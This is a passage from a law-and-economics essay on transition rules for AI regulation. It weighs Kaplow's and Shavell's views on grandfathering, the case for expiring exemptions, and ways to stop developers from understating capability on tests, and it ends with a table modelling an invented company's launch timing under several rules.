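The rising share removes the cliff, but owners still lose a little by growing between $900 million and $1 billion. Under the bracket method, they always gain by growing. Both versions bring in less from midsized companies than the bill does.

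A government can make a developer's duties increase with capability, even though it cannot half shut down a system. A developer might first have to report what its system can do, then accept outside testing, then get approval before release, with a takeover possible only at the highest level. Developers would then have less reason to avoid any one level. Some might still stay just below a threshold, as banks did when they began to cluster below $100 billion after regulators split the $50 billion threshold into several. A new model might also pass several levels in one training run, before the developer had done what the lower levels required.

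Lawmakers can also weaken a rule slightly instead of delaying it. Kaplow prefers this when the last part of a reform does the least good, because applying 90 percent of the reform now may then lose much less than 10 percent of the benefit. The opposite may be true of a rule against catastrophic systems, because the most dangerous systems are the ones lawmakers would least want to exempt.

### Whether to spare earlier investment

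Economists have also debated whether a new rule should spare earlier investments at all. Louis Kaplow argued against such relief in 1986, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*. He later wrote that readers had sometimes missed the paper's qualifications, and blamed this partly on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

Kaplow starts from the premise that the risk of a new law resembles the risk of a flood. People who expect disaster relief build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief if regulators ban its product will make too much of something that may turn out to be dangerous. Without relief, it weighs that possibility in advance.

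Shavell accepts this reasoning where companies pay for all the harm they cause, but replies that most regulation sets standards instead. A factory that must install a particular smoke scrubber can't choose a different one because it expects an exemption. This reply is weak for AI, because American law lets developers make most decisions about what to build and when to release it. Shavell concedes that exemptions can affect choices that regulation does not control, and a release date is one of them.

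Kaplow also assumes that the reform is desirable for everyone it covers. Shavell disputes this with an example. An old safety device leaves a 7 percent risk of an accident that would cost $700,000. A new device costs $20,000 and would reduce the risk to 5 percent. A new factory should install the new device, but at the old factory it would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so exempting that factory saves society $6,000. If instead the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would reduce the risk to 4 percent, the device would prevent $27,000 of expected harm, and the old factory should switch too.

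This argument depends on an earlier precaution that lasts and still works. It could justify exempting a data center with slightly outdated security equipment. It does not cover repeated work such as monitoring a model, which a developer can change at any time. It also gives little reason to exempt a developer that took no precautions, unless adding them later would be unusually expensive. The argument does not apply to a takeover, because transferring shares does not require anyone to replace working equipment.

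Insurance is another point of disagreement. Kaplow argues that owners can insure themselves or spread their money across many companies, and that government relief discourages them from managing the risk. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses for many people at once. He concludes that new rules should be somewhat milder than they would otherwise be. For AI, an employee whose savings are mostly in one developer's shares is at greater risk than a pension fund with a small stake in each developer, which needs little protection.

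Finally, Kaplow assumes for much of his analysis that the government makes good rules and that people know its policy on relief in advance. If the government bans a harmless product, fear of the ban will have reduced useful production. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues against him even in taxation, where his case at first seems strongest, because it finds guaranteed exemptions efficient for certain tax changes.

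Kaplow has the better argument about rushing, because an AI exemption rewards choices that developers are still free to make. Shavell's argument is stronger for equipment that would be wasteful to replace. A law can account for both arguments by exempting particular equipment instead of whole systems or companies.

Any exemption should also expire. American clean air law exempted power plants built before 1970, and Shavell notes that many were still running decades later and producing most of the industry's air pollution. Huber (2019) explains that owners have a reason to keep old assets running when the rules apply only to new ones. A review of environmental cases, *Grandfathering* (2019), found that such exemptions remove the incentive to clean up before a rule takes effect, though they are sometimes the only possible approach. An exemption that ends after two years burdens the public less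 than a permanent one and gives companies less reason to rush.

### Measuring what a system can do

Fishery managers can look up when a boat first landed a catch, but there is no record of a model's capability until somebody tests for it. The score also depends on how hard the tester tries, because a model may do much better with software tools, more computing time or extra training on the task. A developer that wants to stay below the trigger threshold can test its model without them.

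Suppose a trigger applies to any system that can solve 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. A developer whose model could solve 60 runs a weak test and reports 48. Officials could lower the threshold to 40, but that would also catch an honest developer whose model can solve only 45. If the trigger depended on what the developer knew, the developer's safest course would be not to test. The law would have to require the tests and let outsiders repeat them with full access to the model.

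Penalties can only partly deter a company from understating its system's ability to avoid a state takeover, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. The invented AI company is worth 100 in private hands and 40 under state control. Even if it loses everything when officials discover the concealment, it gains by concealing unless the chance of discovery is at least 60 percent. If the government pays honest owners enough to leave them with 80, and owners caught concealing get nothing, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Compensation can therefore make a capability trigger easier to enforce as well as reduce the rush.

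Payment and exemptions can also tempt companies to mislead officials. A developer may exaggerate the value of an old model when officials set its price, or claim that a new model is only an update of an exempt one. Officials can compare what a company tells them with what it tells investors and customers. They can also require developers to deposit a dated copy or digital fingerprint of each model, so that nobody can later pass off a new model as an old one.

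Training compute is easier to measure and could be used to determine who must take the tests. The test results could then determine what the government may do. Officials would need the power to lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient.

Testers also need to be in place before the trigger takes effect. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later. Trained staff and access agreements would let officials give developers less notice before acting. But developers would learn what the government was considering once it began hiring people to measure takeover-level systems, so the notice period might start with the first job advertisement.

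### The invented launch under each rule

The invented company plans to launch in month 18, and the law takes effect in month 12. The table shows how each drafting choice changes the company's decision when the chance of enforcement is 0.8. The company hears about the law in month 0 unless otherwise noted in a row.

| Rule | Value if it keeps to its plan | Value if it launches in month 12 | What the company does |
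|---|---|---|---|
| Spares any system launched by month 12 | 52 | 64 | Hurries by six months |
| Spares only systems launched before the announcement | 52 | 16 | Keeps to its plan |
| Spares systems launched by month 12, with two months' notice | 52 | Cannot finish in time | Keeps to its plan |
| Freezes all launches until the law takes effect | 52 | No exemption to gain | Keeps to its plan |
| Spares systems launched by month 12, but only from a third of the loss | 52 | 32 | Keeps to its plan |
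| Spares systems launched by month 12 and pays other owners 40 | 84 | 64 | Keeps to its plan |
| Phases in the loss for launches from month 12 to month 36 | 88 | 64 | Hurries by one month |

The two-month row assumes that the company can at most double its pace. It would hear about the law in month 10 with eight months of work left, so it could launch in month 14 at the earliest. Short notice would not stop a developer with a finished model, because it could release the model within days.

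Under the phased rule, each month of delay after month 12 adds 2.5 to the loss from state control, or an expected 2 given the chance of enforcement. Bringing the launch forward by one month costs 1 and saves 2. A second month would cost another 3 to save 2, so the company stops at one. Many companies would hurry slightly, but none would have a reason to move a launch forward by six months.

A payment of just over 15 would be enough to stop this company from rushing. A company planning to launch in month 13 could reach the exemption at a cost of only 1, so the government would have to pay it almost the entire loss of 60 to stop it. Compensation therefore works best against the long, expensive rushes that are most likely to cut into testing.

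The cut-off date does not stop companies from launching early to win users who will resist enforcement. In the earlier example, those users were worth 30 to the company, enough to justify bringing forward a launch due in month 17. A payment of 40 would reduce their value to 10, and only launches due within about three months of the date would still be worth bringing forward. A freeze on launches would prevent all of these early launches if it began before the companies were ready.
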